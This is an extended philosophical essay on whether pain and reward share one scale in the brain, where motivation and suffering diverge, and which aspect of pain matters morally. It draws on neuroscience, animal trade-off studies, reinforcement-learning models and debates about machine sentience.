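People also pay to spare others pain. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, one member of each of 63 pairs bid money to reduce painful stimulation, and higher bids meant less pain. The average bid was 8.1 units when the bidder would feel the pain, 9.3 when a loved one would and 9.5 when a stranger would. The bidders couldn't feel the stranger's pain, so they weren't paying to avoid feeling it themselves. They may have expected to feel guilty, or they may have thought that a stranger's pain was bad. If they thought it was bad, people weigh more than their own future feelings when they compare pain with money.

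### Where pain and pleasure overlap in the brain

Pain and pleasure activate many of the same parts of the brain. The anterior cingulate cortex and the insula respond to both painful heat and chocolate. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that researchers have mostly studied for its role in reward, responds to both money and pain. The brain releases its own opioids during both painful and pleasant events, and blocking them with naloxone makes food less enjoyable.

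We would expect this overlap if the brain used one scale, but the overlap is weak evidence that it does. A scanner averages the activity of many thousands of neurons at each point, so different neurons at the same point could be responding to pain and to chocolate. Some regions may also respond to anything important, good or bad, so their activity would reflect how much something matters but not whether to seek or avoid it.

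The effects of pain and pleasure on each other are more informative. Pleasant smells, music and good food all reduce pain. Animals in pain, in turn, eat less of the foods they like, and morphine restores their appetite. To explain such effects, Howard Fields proposes that the brain suppresses pain whenever something more important is at stake, such as a large reward or a greater danger. To do that, the brain must first compare the pain with whatever else is at stake.

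If Fields is right, though, someone might take a painful job either because the pay outweighs the pain or because the prospect of the pay has made the pain smaller. Conversely, when people choose between mixtures of money and pain, the ventral striatum responds less to the expected money if pain comes with it. The cook's fixed values of −8 for the burn and +3 for the meal are therefore a simplification, since each may change when the other is present.

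### Offers of pain and money in the scanner

Coll, Slimani and colleagues (2022), in *The neural signature of the decision value of future pain*, scanned 57 people while they accepted or rejected offers of money in return for taking a painful electric shock. Each person considered 100 offers, which used ten levels of shock and ten sums of money, according to the Quebec Pain Research Network (QPRN) summary *The decision value of future pain* (2022).

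Activity in the ventral striatum rose when money was on offer and fell in proportion to the pain on offer. Senior researcher Mathieu Roy calls this "almost a common currency" in McGill University's *No pain, no gain?* (2022). A region that responded only to importance should have become more active for both.

The team also used machine learning to find a pattern across the whole brain that predicted how much pain each offer involved. The same pattern predicted whether the person would accept. This is partly expected, because people refuse large shocks more often than small ones, so anything that tracks shock size will predict refusals to some extent. A stricter test would be whether the pattern can distinguish between two people who respond differently to the same offer.

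Some parts of the pattern grew with both pain and money, which suggests that they reflect importance. Others grew with money and shrank with pain, as a measure of value should. The pattern differed from the one produced by feeling a shock but overlapped with the one produced by looking at unpleasant pictures. Since unpleasant pictures don't excite nociceptors, this gives some support to the idea that people weigh how bad a future pain will be rather than how strongly it will excite their nociceptors. But the offers and pictures, unlike the shocks, appeared on a screen, which may explain part of the similarity.

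It is also unclear what the activity in the ventral striatum reflected. *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* points out that a stronger response to a larger reward could mean that the animal expects something better or that it is trying harder. A threat of punishment helps to separate the two explanations, because the threat makes the animal's situation worse but can make it try harder. Coll's result fits value better than effort, because activity fell as the shocks got larger.

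Another possibility is that the activity reflected how willing the person was to accept the offer. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports recordings from 125 neurons in the ventral striatum of two monkeys. One neuron, which the paper describes as representative, fired more for a more valuable object, but only when the monkey was about to choose that object. More money makes people more willing to accept an offer and more pain makes them less willing, so neurons of this kind would produce the rise and fall that Coll's team saw. Their activity would then reflect the result of the comparison, and the comparison itself might happen elsewhere.

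Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can reflect different things during a single decision. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) offered 28 people money paired with painful shocks. Activity in this region followed how much the whole offer was worth to them while they considered it, then how confident they were when they committed to an answer.

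### Hermit crabs and bumblebees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer of them left a preferred kind of shell than a less preferred one. Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells, but when the researchers later offered them a new one, they were more likely than unshocked crabs to take it, approached it sooner and spent less time inspecting it.

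A simple reflex would have driven the crabs out of either kind of shell at the same strength of shock. But a crab may fit differently in the two kinds, so it may have received a weaker shock in one of them. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) avoided this problem by changing the smell of the water instead of the shell. Crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to abandon their shells when shocked.

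In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C, with a different colour marking each type. When the unheated feeders held strong sugar water, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the researchers weakened the sugar water in the unheated feeders, the bees fed more from the hot ones.

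The bees chose by colour, so they were relying on what they had learned and not just reacting to heat under their feet. This rules out the explanation that sugar merely numbs the nerves that detect heat. To decide, the brain must have combined a memory of heat with a memory of sweetness.

These trade-offs are evidence of something more flexible than a reflex, but they don't prove that a crab or a bee feels pain. Adler and Tso (1974), in *"Decision"-Making in Bacteria*, put bacteria in a solution that contained both a chemical they swim towards and one they swim away from. The bacteria followed whichever chemical had the stronger effect. A bacterium has no neurons, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. A programmer could also write a few lines of code that make a robot trade battery charge against heat damage.

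People who think insects feel pain can answer that the bees did more than bacteria do, since they learned which colour meant heat and used this before they landed. The learning does make the bees look more sentient, but the trade-off adds little. It shows that the bees' brains have some way of weighing heat against sugar, whether or not the heat feels unpleasant to them.

### Learning about reward and punishment separately

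In the learning rule used for the cook, a punishment is just a negative reward. Kenneth Kishida and his colleagues think the brain instead learns about good and bad outcomes in two separate systems and combines what they learn only when it has to choose. They call this valence-partitioned reinforcement learning.

Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022) give a biological reason for this in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*. Dopamine neurons pause when an outcome is disappointing, but they fire only about four times a second at rest, so their firing rate has little room to fall further for a broken leg than for a stubbed toe.

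In the two-system theory, each system has its own forecast and its own error:

reward error = gain + γ₊V₊(next) − V₊(now)

punishment error = size of the loss + γ₋V₋(next) − V₋(now)

The reward system treats any loss as though nothing had happened, and the punishment system ignores gains in the same way. Each corrects its own forecast by a fraction of its own error. When the learner has to choose, it subtracts the expected punishment from the expected reward:

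V = V₊ − V₋

Suppose that every time the cook uses the pan, she gets a meal worth 3 and a burn worth −8. With one scale, she stores a value of −5 for the pan. With two systems, she stores a 3 and an 8, and still gets −5 when she subtracts. If someone then hands her a cloth to hold the pan with, having the separate numbers lets her leave out the burn and see that the meal is worth having, whereas if she has stored only the −5, she has to work out some other way how much of it came from the burn.

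Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, tested the theory on 47 volunteers. Over 150 rounds, each volunteer chose between two pictures. Some pictures had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning money, and others had the same chances of losing it. After about one round in three, the volunteers rated how they felt about its outcome.

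The two-system model explained their choices much better than the standard model. It led by 164 points on a logarithmic measure where a lead of five counts as very strong evidence. The best estimate was that people corrected their forecasts by 66% of the error for losses but only 20% for gains, though the range of plausible values for the difference just included zero. They also gave much less weight to losses further ahead than to gains equally far ahead.

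The better fit doesn't show that the brain has two systems. If both systems learned at the same rate and discounted the future equally, subtracting one error from the other would give the standard error, and V would match a one-scale learner's stored value at every step. The two values can differ when there are further choices to come, because the punishment system's calculation uses the most punishing option. But each round of this task had only one choice, so the better fit must come mainly from letting gains and losses have different learning rates and discounts. The rival model had a single learning rate, and a one-scale model that learned faster from losses than from gains might have done nearly as well.

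The ratings of how people felt are more helpful, because a single scale treats a missed gain and an unexpected loss of the same size as the same disappointment. The volunteers did not feel the same about them:

| What happened | Weight in the rating |
|---|---|
| More reward than expected | +0.92 |
| Less reward than expected | −0.33 |
| More punishment than expected | −1.4 |
| Less punishment than expected | +0.13 |

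An unexpected loss had about four times the effect of a missed gain. The expected value of the option a volunteer picked also affected the ratings (+1.4), but that of the rejected option did not. Using these quantities, the model predicted the ratings of people whose data were not used to fit it, with a typical correlation of 0.65. The volunteers' feelings therefore depended on the same kinds of quantity that explained their choices, as they must for the argument to hold, but the model accounted for only about 42% of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

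The punishments in this experiment were losses of about a dollar, and the result could be more or less likely to hold for pain. If people keep dollars won and dollars lost separate even though they share a unit, they might be more likely to keep pain and money separate. But people have to learn to mind losing a dollar, and the brain may handle that loss quite differently from a burn.

No picture could both win and lose the volunteers money, so they never had to learn about something with a good side and a bad side. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* gives the example of cycling to work, which saves time but sometimes leaves you soaked. It argues that earlier human experiments couldn't show how good and bad past outcomes combine in one decision. It found that competing values impair learning about rewards, which suggests that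 learning from good outcomes and learning from bad ones are not fully independent.

The biology is also uncertain. Some dopamine neurons become more active after something aversive, and Sands and colleagues suggest that these neurons or serotonin might carry the punishment error. But Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, concludes that these neurons don't seem to signal negative value or errors about punishment in general. Some may only be reacting to the physical impact of the stimulus.

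Two sets of neurons could still share a single scale. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* models the fruit fly, which has one group of dopamine neurons for good outcomes and another for bad ones. In one version of the model, the first group signals that things went better than expected, for whatever reason, and the second that they went worse. A shock weaker than the fly had learned to expect would excite the "good" neurons, even though nothing good had happened. In Kishida's theory, only the punishment system would respond to the weaker shock. Researchers could look for this difference in people by recording brain activity when a pain is milder than expected.

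### One signal or consistent choices

Economists have long known that if someone's choices are consistent, each option can be given a number so that she always picks the option with the higher number. Consistent means that she can rank any two options, and that if she prefers a shock to an hour of arithmetic, and the arithmetic to losing $5, she also prefers the shock to losing $5. This holds however her brain reaches its decisions, so her choices can fit on one scale even if no neuron represents that scale. Finding that people make orderly trade-offs therefore doesn't show that their brains have a single signal for value.

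However, what people will pay to avoid pain can change with circumstances. In *The price of pain and the value of suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009), people bid in auctions for relief from painful shocks. The amount they paid depended heavily on how much cash they had just received and how strong other recent shocks had been, but not on how wealthy they were. This suggests that the brain has no fixed exchange rate between pain and money, because with a fixed rate, a little extra cash shouldn't have changed what they paid much.

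This is easier to explain if people store the badness of a shock separately and work out its price when someone asks. The stored badness could stay the same while the price rose and fell with the amount of money they had. Researchers who use money to measure how much someone learned from a pain therefore have to keep that person's cash and other recent pains constant. Otherwise, they may mistake a change in the price for a change in the aversion.

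A stricter test of a shared scale would compare three things, such as pain, money and mental effort. An experimenter could find out how much money a person wants for accepting a certain shock, the most mental effort she would put in to avoid it, and how much money she wants for that effort. If she uses one scale, the two amounts of money should match. Experiments that trade pain against only one other thing can't check this.

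The argument included the claim that the brain stores goods and harms on one scale. The evidence doesn't establish this, but the argument requires only that what the cook learned from the burn can count against the meal when she is deciding, and that a worse burn counts for more. People, crabs and bees all behave as though this is true. Their behavior could be explained equally well by a single store or by two stores that are combined only at the moment of choice.

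## Where motivation and suffering come apart

Whether the brain has one store or two, the argument implies that a burn that felt worse should leave a stronger aversion. A bolder claim is that the same holds for suffering, so people should be most averse to whatever made them suffer most. This claim has many apparent counterexamples. For instance, people crave things they no longer enjoy, and suffer for years from conditions they can do nothing about.

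### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the drive to get something "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". He judges liking in rats by their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When Berridge and his colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from part of a rat's brain, the rat stopped feeding itself but still licked its lips at sugar. Extra dopamine made rodents work harder for sugar without making them lick their lips more. Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids, acting in a few small areas.

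A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of pleasure, just as paw licking is indirect evidence of pain. But people with addictions often say they crave a drug more than ever and enjoy it less.

Another of Berridge's experiments challenges the argument about learning more directly. Rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had never tasted good to them.

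The lever now attracted the rats, although everything they had felt in connection with it was bad. Defenders of the argument can reply that the brain stores what it learned about the salt and works out its value when the need arises, as people seem to do when they put a price on a shock. That is plausible, but it means past feelings determine a motive only if the body's needs stay the same.

Dread and displeasure may be separable, as wanting and liking are. Berridge's group found that disrupting signals in a small part of the ventral striatum could make a rat either eat greedily or act as if a predator were near, depending on the exact spot and on how stressful its surroundings were. Blocking dopamine prevented both reactions. So dread can occur without a painful event, and it may share some mechanisms with wanting. To complete the parallel, researchers would have to make a rat dread a shock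 more without making the shock itself more unpleasant.

Some people seem to stay afraid of things that cause them little pain. A man who is terrified of injections may say each time that it hardly hurt, and be just as frightened a year later. If his dread depended only on how the needle felt, it should have faded. The best objection to treating this as motivation without suffering is that he also felt awful for an hour in the waiting room, and his brain may have learned from that.

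Healthy people can also be motivated without feeling pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes thinks a thought can motivate someone either because it includes something good they expect later, such as being warm after climbing the stairs to fetch a jumper, or because it includes something good happening now, such as a massage. We call only the second kind pleasant. Motivation can also be negative without being unpleasant, as when someone solving an equation thinks of subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and drops the idea.

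These examples only slightly weaken the argument, because the jumper is worth fetching only if being cold is unpleasant. But they do show that a person's motive at a given moment doesn't reliably show how she feels then.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested how people choose between pains they have already felt. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, volunteers put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. Most found the last 30 seconds still painful, but distinctly less so. When the researchers later asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

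The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus half a minute more. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it almost as a principle of logic that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. The simplest rule consistent with this principle is to add up the unpleasantness of every moment. Under this rule, nine painful injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections.

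Suppose a volunteer's discomfort is 8 out of 10 at 14°C and falls steadily to 6 as the water warms. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the way someone sums up a trial:

| Way of summing up the discomfort | Short trial | Long trial | Which seems worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over all the seconds | 480 | 690 | Long |
| Average per second | 8 | 7.7 | Short |
| Average of the worst and last moments | 8 | 7 | Short |

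The volunteers' preference followed the pain they remembered rather than the total amount of pain. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that duration plays a small part in such judgements and that the worst and final moments often dominate them. But their result alone would also fit volunteers judging each trial by its average pain, since a milder ending lowers the average too.

The learning rule used for the cook predicts the wrong choice here, because an extra half-minute of pain can only lower the value of putting a hand in the water. A learner that had repeated both trials until its predictions stopped changing would choose the shorter one.

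Defenders of the argument have two good replies. First, the volunteers had experienced each trial only once, so they were probably relying on memory, and many repetitions might have taught them to prefer the short trial. Second, the warming may have felt like relief. If so, the longer trial added something pleasant as well as more unpleasantness, and the volunteers may have given the relief too much weight.

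The result is a bigger problem for the claim about suffering. On the simplest account, suffering is severe or prolonged unpleasantness, and the volunteers largely ignored how long the pain lasted. If longer pains generally have so little extra effect on memory, someone could suffer for twice as long and be hardly any more determined to avoid the pain next time.

Sedation is a more extreme case, and it provides real examples of patients like the one who begs the dentist to stop but is willing to come back. Doctors often give midazolam, a sedative that stops memories from forming, to patients having a tube passed into the gut. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, by the essayist Brian Tomasik, describes a survey in which German doctors reported that some of these patients moaned or screamed with pain. Most of the doctors had also seen fierce defensive movements or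 had to hold patients down. Yet most patients remembered none of this.

The people whose seizures made them act as if they were in pain show that someone can moan without feeling pain. But a patient awake enough to fight the doctor is probably feeling something.

A patient given midazolam may learn from a painful procedure even if he doesn't remember it. Tomasik cites evidence that the drug leaves learning through dopamine intact. If so, the patient might feel uneasy the next time he is in the clinic, without knowing why. Researchers could test this by comparing how patients react to the room after a painful procedure and after a painless one. If they found no difference, the painful procedure would be a clear case of suffering that left no motive behind.

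### Suffering that teaches nothing

A cook who gets burned learns to use a cloth, but it is much less clear what anyone learns from ten years of back pain. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, argue that much pain that seems excessive is normal. They compare pain to a smoke detector, which is set to go off even for burnt toast because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. If leaving an injury unguarded did a hundred times as much harm as guarding a healthy limb, feeling pain would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an injury was more than about 1%. Most pains near that threshold would be false alarms.

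This explains why a healthy pain system often hurts people for no benefit, but not why some pains last for years. Nesse and Schulkin point to mechanisms that respond to repeated damage by lowering the threshold for pain and making it harder to ignore. That is useful while an injury is healing, but because the system becomes more sensitive the more it is used, it can evidently stay sensitive after the injury has healed.

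Under the learning rule, a person learns little from constant pain. Suppose back pain adds a punishment of −5 to every moment of a woman's life, whatever she does, and γ is 0.9. In her forecast, this moment's pain counts as −5, the next moment's as −4.5, the one after that as −4.05, and so on, for a total of −50. Once her forecasts include the −50, the pain no longer produces errors, so she learns nothing more from it. It doesn't affect her choices either, because it makes every option worse by the same 50.

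The best reply is that she has already learned all she could. The −50 is still in her forecasts, and if a doctor offered her a cure, it would be the only option without the −50. She would probably pay a lot for it. In practice, chronic pain also varies with movement, rest and medicine, so people can learn what makes it better or worse. The rats with injured nerves learned this way when they came to prefer the place where they had received a spinal painkiller. So chronic pain can make people suffer without teaching them anything new, and still strongly affect their choices when relief is available.

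This reply works less well for depression. Someone who has been miserable for months often can't say what caused it, and perhaps her brain can't identify the cause either. If her brain links the misery to whatever she was doing or thinking at the time, she will come to dislike seeing friends and making plans, which may make her worse. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that low mood may have evolved from physical pain. Low mood might sometimes help by getting people to give up on something that isn't working, but many people remain depressed long after they have given up.

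Grief is different again, because its cause is usually obvious. A mother whose child has died knows why she is suffering, but there may be nothing she could have done differently and nothing she can do now. The prospect of grief might still be useful, because parents who dread losing a child will watch the child near a road. They need to expect that the loss would be terrible, and perhaps they would find that harder to believe if people recovered from such losses in a week. Even so, it is the dread that leads parents to protect the child, and most of the suffering comes too late to prevent the death.

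### The missing zero

The woman's back pain makes every option worse by the same amount, so an observer who saw only her choices couldn't detect it. The same is true of any constant, c, added to every reward in an endless task, as in the earlier example where the reward for a burn rose from −8 to +2. The value of every situation changes by:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ), which is why adding 10 with γ = 0.9 raised every value by 100. The prediction errors stay the same because the changes cancel: each error gains c from the new reward and γ × c/(1 − γ) from the next situation's value, and loses c/(1 − γ) from the present one. The learner's choices therefore show that it values one situation less than another, but not whether the lower-valued situation is bad or only less good.

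The result applies to a learner whose forecasts have settled. A learner that starts with every value at 0 may behave differently at first. If all the rewards are negative, the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it will tend to explore more than it would if the rewards were all positive.

A more important exception is a task that the learner can end. For example, a player might lose 1 point per move in a game she can leave at any time without penalty. With γ = 0.9, playing forever is worth −10, so she leaves. If we add 10 to the reward for each move, playing forever is worth +90, so she stays. The constant affects her choice because she stops receiving it when she leaves.

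Tomasik considers using this exception to define the zero, so that an experience is bad if the person would rather have nothing in its place. People sometimes make this choice, for example when they ask for a general anaesthetic. But Tomasik says he could still tell pain from pleasure even if he knew exactly when he would die and couldn't change it. A simple program has no idea of death, and it can't learn from what happens after the final state, so what it "prefers" depends on the value the programmer gave that state. And people may choose to stay awake through something awful because they want to see their baby born.

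Perhaps bad experiences are the ones people try to get away from, and good ones are those they seek. An essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who imagined building a robot that learned only from pleasure. If the robot enjoyed looking after an injured leg, it would try to injure its leg. If it enjoyed avoiding injuries, it would look for danger to avoid. If we moved all its feelings up the scale until none was negative, it would still yell for help when injured, and Schubert doubted that this would get rid of the pain.

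The robot shows that injury has to be worse than the alternatives, but "worse" is again a comparison. Seeking one thing is also often the same as avoiding another. When a hungry person walks to the kitchen, we can't tell from her route whether she is looking for food or trying to escape hunger.

In Byrnes's model, zero does affect behaviour, because the brain keeps thoughts with positive motivational valence and drops those with negative valence. If every thought's valence fell by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, but many thoughts that used to lead to action would now be negative. The person would think of getting up, drop the idea, think of phoning a friend, and drop that too. Byrnes proposes that this produces symptoms much like depression, and that raising every thought's valence by the same amount produces something like mania.

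If he is right, a constant shift can change what people do even when they can't leave the game. But the zero here is the point at which people stop acting, and finding it wouldn't show the point at which they start to feel bad. The thought of subtracting 3 from both sides of an equation is below this zero and isn't unpleasant, while the thought of climbing cold stairs to get a jumper is above it even though it is unpleasant.

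The brain is probably the most promising place to look. *Reducing Suffering* suggests, as Kishida's theory does, that the brain handles good and bad outcomes separately, and adds that this would save energy. A single system would have to fire steadily so that it could slow down to signal something bad, whereas two systems could stay fairly quiet until something good or bad happened.

With two systems, the natural zero is the state in which neither is very active. Adding a constant to every reward would then change something researchers could measure, even if the animal's choices stayed the same. Researchers would still need to know which system produced the bad feelings. They can ask people, but with animals they would have to judge from what the animal avoids, and avoidance can't show whether an option is bad or just less good than the alternative.

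### Relative and absolute intensity

Choices also don't show how intense a feeling is in absolute terms. The cook refused the meal because reaching for the pan was worth −6 and the meal was worth +3. If every value were ten times as large, she would compare −60 with +30 and still refuse. So two people who both want exactly $5 to accept a shock might differ greatly in how much it hurts, provided everything else in their lives feels proportionally stronger or weaker to them too.

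This matters most when comparing species. The bumblebees that accepted a hot feeder for sweeter food showed how much heat mattered to them compared with sugar. The worst pain a bee can have may feel no worse than a mild cramp does to a person, and the bee might still stop everything else to escape it because nothing in its life feels worse. The bee's pain could instead be as bad as ours, and the trade-off with sugar would look the same.

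An animal with many competing needs could rank them using either a wide range of feelings or finer distinctions within a narrow range. A thermometer, similarly, can have more marks without being longer. So even if we knew how many levels of pain an animal can tell apart, we wouldn't know how bad the top level is.

Functionalists think that a feeling is just what it does in the mind, so rescaling or shifting all the numbers without changing anything else would leave the feelings the same. *Reducing Suffering* takes this view. Functionalism removes the puzzle about two learners that are identical except for their numbers, but real animals differ in many other ways. A functionalist still has to say which of those differences make one animal's pain worse than another's, and how an animal trades off pain against sugar isn't enough to tell us.

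### Learning without feeling

All the cases so far involve creatures that probably feel something. A short computer program can apply the same learning rule as the cook and, after a few simulated burns, avoid the simulated pan. If the program feels nothing, then credit assignment doesn't require unpleasantness, and an animal's ability to learn from damage is weak evidence that it feels bad. The rats with severed spinal cords that learned to hold up a leg already suggested this, but their learning was very limited, whereas artificial learners can plan many steps ahead.

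Tomasik thinks such programs feel at least a little. He thinks sentience has no sharp boundary, and that a program that learns from reward is slightly like a mind, just as a rock with two holes and a crack looks slightly like a face. He describes a robot that measures light, temperature and its own energy. It works out which of the three is furthest from its usual level of reward, sends the result to the rest of its program, and later reports it from memory. This roughly satisfies one leading theory of consciousness, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

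Most people would conclude that the theory needs more conditions. Tomasik accepts that it is easy to build something trivial that passes any single test, and recommends using many tests together. He still concludes that the robot is marginally sentient, with far less going on in it than in a fruit fly. But being similar to a conscious thing in some respects may not amount to having a little consciousness, just as a rock that looks slightly like a face isn't slightly able to see.

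Simple learning programs are awkward for the argument about unpleasantness whether or not they feel anything. If they feel nothing, the argument's defenders need to explain why the same computation comes with feeling in a brain. If they feel bad when punished, the claim that learning tracks unpleasantness holds, but only because anything that learns this way would count as feeling.

*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* asks whether a conscious machine could learn well without suffering. Agarwal and Edelman start from Metzinger's conditions for suffering and consider removing the machine's model of itself, its negative feelings, or its sense that those feelings are simply real. They reject all three because each would probably make the machine worse at learning or acting. They prefer a machine that identifies with bare awareness, as some experienced meditators claim to do.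 It would still have bad feelings and try to avoid them, but wouldn't experience them as happening to itself.

They also suggest switching the self-model off during routine work and back on for difficult or dangerous decisions. On their account, the machine couldn't suffer while the self-model was off. But people suffer most when they are in danger, so this might prevent only the milder suffering.

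Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether either method would preserve performance. They cite evolutionary simulations by Edelman and a colleague in which learners with only positive feelings about their successes did less well than learners that alternated between positive and negative feelings. This suggests that removing negative feelings would hurt performance, but it doesn't show that a learner needs to suffer from them. A better test would be whether meditators who report pain without distress learn to avoid painful heat as fast as other people. If they do, distress isn't necessary for that kind of learning.

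### Why a penalty might have to hurt

If a machine can learn from a number, it is puzzling that people have to learn from something as awful as pain. In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) think most evolutionary explanations don't address this question. They argue that an engineer can connect motivation directly to outcomes, so stronger motivation doesn't explain why creatures have feelings. For example, a self-driving car can avoid crashes without being afraid of them. They add that withdrawing from a thorn needs only a reflex, and that later aversion and credit assignment need only information.

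Their own proposal is that pain is a cost that keeps signals honest. Chicks in a nest compete for food by begging loudly, which uses energy. If begging took no energy, every chick would beg as loudly as it could and the parent couldn't tell which was hungriest. The energy it takes makes loud begging worthwhile only for a chick that badly needs the food. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that processes in the brain similarly bid for control of what the animal does, and that pain reflects the cost of bidding. A process with little to gain shouldn't bid high, which makes the bids more reliable and lets the brain learn more from the results.

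One problem with the comparison is that the parts of a brain, unlike rival chicks, live or die together, so they gain less from exaggerating. The theory could still hold if learning strengthened whichever process won control, since exaggeration would then spread within the brain even when it harmed the animal. A more serious problem is that the penalty doesn't have to hurt. An auction program can deduct points from each bidder, and the deduction is only information. Kolodny and colleagues rejected credit assignment as the purpose of felt pain because it requires only information, and the same objection seems to apply to their own theory.

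They also think the short and dangerous lives of people born without pain strengthen the case that feeling matters beyond information. But people who can't feel pain usually lack the information too, so a better comparison would be with people who receive the warning but don't mind it.

The writer Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes that pain has to hurt so that people can't overrule it too easily. He describes many systems as having two levels. A company's managers can plan quickly and cleverly, but their plans may rest on false assumptions, and bankruptcy is a slow, crude check that they can't overrule. In a person, planning is the fast level and pain is the check, which keeps signaling the state of the body whatever the person plans to do.

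Gwern contrasts this with an imaginary creature, borrowed from the psychologist Morsella, that enjoys running over burning sand because the sand lies between it and water. If the water isn't there, or the sand is hotter than expected, nothing makes the creature stop. It might even run in circles for fun until it was crippled. Gwern's main evidence that people would misuse a pain they could dismiss is that Brand's patients switched off the warning shock when it was inconvenient. He also describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, with a mutation that partly damages their sense of pain. They feel pain only briefly, and they have many broken bones and scars. Pain may have to last to protect an injury, although the Marsilis' pain may also be weaker or slower to begin.

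Gwern accepts that people can act despite pain. They go to the gym and accept vaccinations, and a trapped climber may cut off his own hand to survive. But he argues that they have to endure the pain each time, and that if the expected benefit doesn't arrive, the continuing pain will eventually count against the plan that caused it.

This explains why pain is so hard to ignore better than the auction does. It also helps to explain chronic pain, because a brain that could silence a useless pain could silence a useful one by mistake. Metzinger connects suffering with people's inability to detach themselves from pain. If Gwern is right, that inability makes them act on a lesson but doesn't teach it. Someone could learn everything she needed from the first minute of a burn and go on suffering so that she kept her hand still.

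But a programmer could also write a penalty that the planning part of a machine can't edit, and nobody would expect it to hurt for that reason alone. Gwern answers, almost by definition, that the motivation is itself the feeling of pain, and that a pain that doesn't motivate isn't what we mean by pain. The uneditable penalty would then be painful too, which would be surprising. If it isn't painful, he has explained why the penalty must be impossible to switch off, but not why anyone feels it.

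The psychologist William James had a different reason to think that feelings affect behavior. *The social origins of consciousness* recounts his observation that harmful things mostly feel bad and beneficial things mostly feel good. If feelings had no effects, he could see no reason why burns shouldn't be delightful and breathing agony. Natural selection could match feelings to harms and benefits only if the feelings changed what animals did. *The value of consciousness* develops a similar idea, that experience evolved to signal to an animal roughly how good or bad its state is for survival and reproduction. Because the signal is only rough, this idea allows for some pains to be useless.

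James's argument is a good one against the view that feelings are separate from the brain's activity and have no effects. It is weaker against a functionalist, who can say that the bad feeling of a burn is the brain's evaluation of it, so the feeling could never have failed to match the evaluation. The argument also doesn't show what the feelings are for. Burns would have come to feel bad even if the feeling only made animals let go of hot things faster and didn't teach them to avoid hot things in future.

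## Which of them matters morally

People can think it wrong to burn someone without knowing what purpose the bad feeling of a burn serves. But a burn involves nociception, a sensation, unpleasantness and perhaps suffering, and it is less obvious which of these makes burning someone wrong.

Suppose a nurse has one dose of local anaesthetic and two patients who need stitches. One has pain asymbolia and says that needles hurt but don't bother him. The other finds them agonising. Nearly everyone would give the dose to the second patient, although the needle excites nociceptors in both and both call it painful. This suggests that the moral importance of pain depends on how bad it feels.

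### The patient who doesn't mind

The reasoning behind the nurse's choice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person with asymbolia has the sensation of pain without the unpleasantness.
2. That sensation is not bad for him in itself.
3. Unpleasantness without the sensation of pain is still bad for the person who feels it.
4. So the unpleasantness of an ordinary pain, and not the sensation, is what is bad in itself.

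It is uncertain whether people with asymbolia lack the unpleasantness of pain, since Klein thinks their pain is normal. Hawkins points out in *Subjectivists Should Say* that they often smile, and sometimes laugh, at things that would normally be very painful. She concludes from their complete indifference that the pain probably isn't unpleasant for them. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that an unpleasant pain would bother anyone who had it.

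In *Passé Pains*, Bramble discusses people who are unbothered by certain pains that still feel the same as ever. He thinks these pains have stopped being bad for them because the pains are "just more of the same", and that the people implicitly recognise this. His explanation suits a familiar ache in an old knee, but it is harder to apply to someone who has had migraines for ten years and still dreads each one.

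Sticking pins in someone who doesn't mind the pain can still be wrong, even if the pain isn't bad in itself, because the pins damage his skin and he may not want strangers doing it. He is also less likely than other people to pull away from a hot stove, so his family may owe him more protection than they owe anyone else. He seems to have no claim to relief from the pain, but a nurse with plenty of anaesthetic should probably offer it anyway, because she may have misunderstood him.

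Ploner's stroke patient had an unpleasant feeling in his arm but no clear pain. He wanted to avoid the feeling, which suggests that it was bad for him. Nausea, a more common example, doesn't feel like a burn or a pinprick but can be worse than either.

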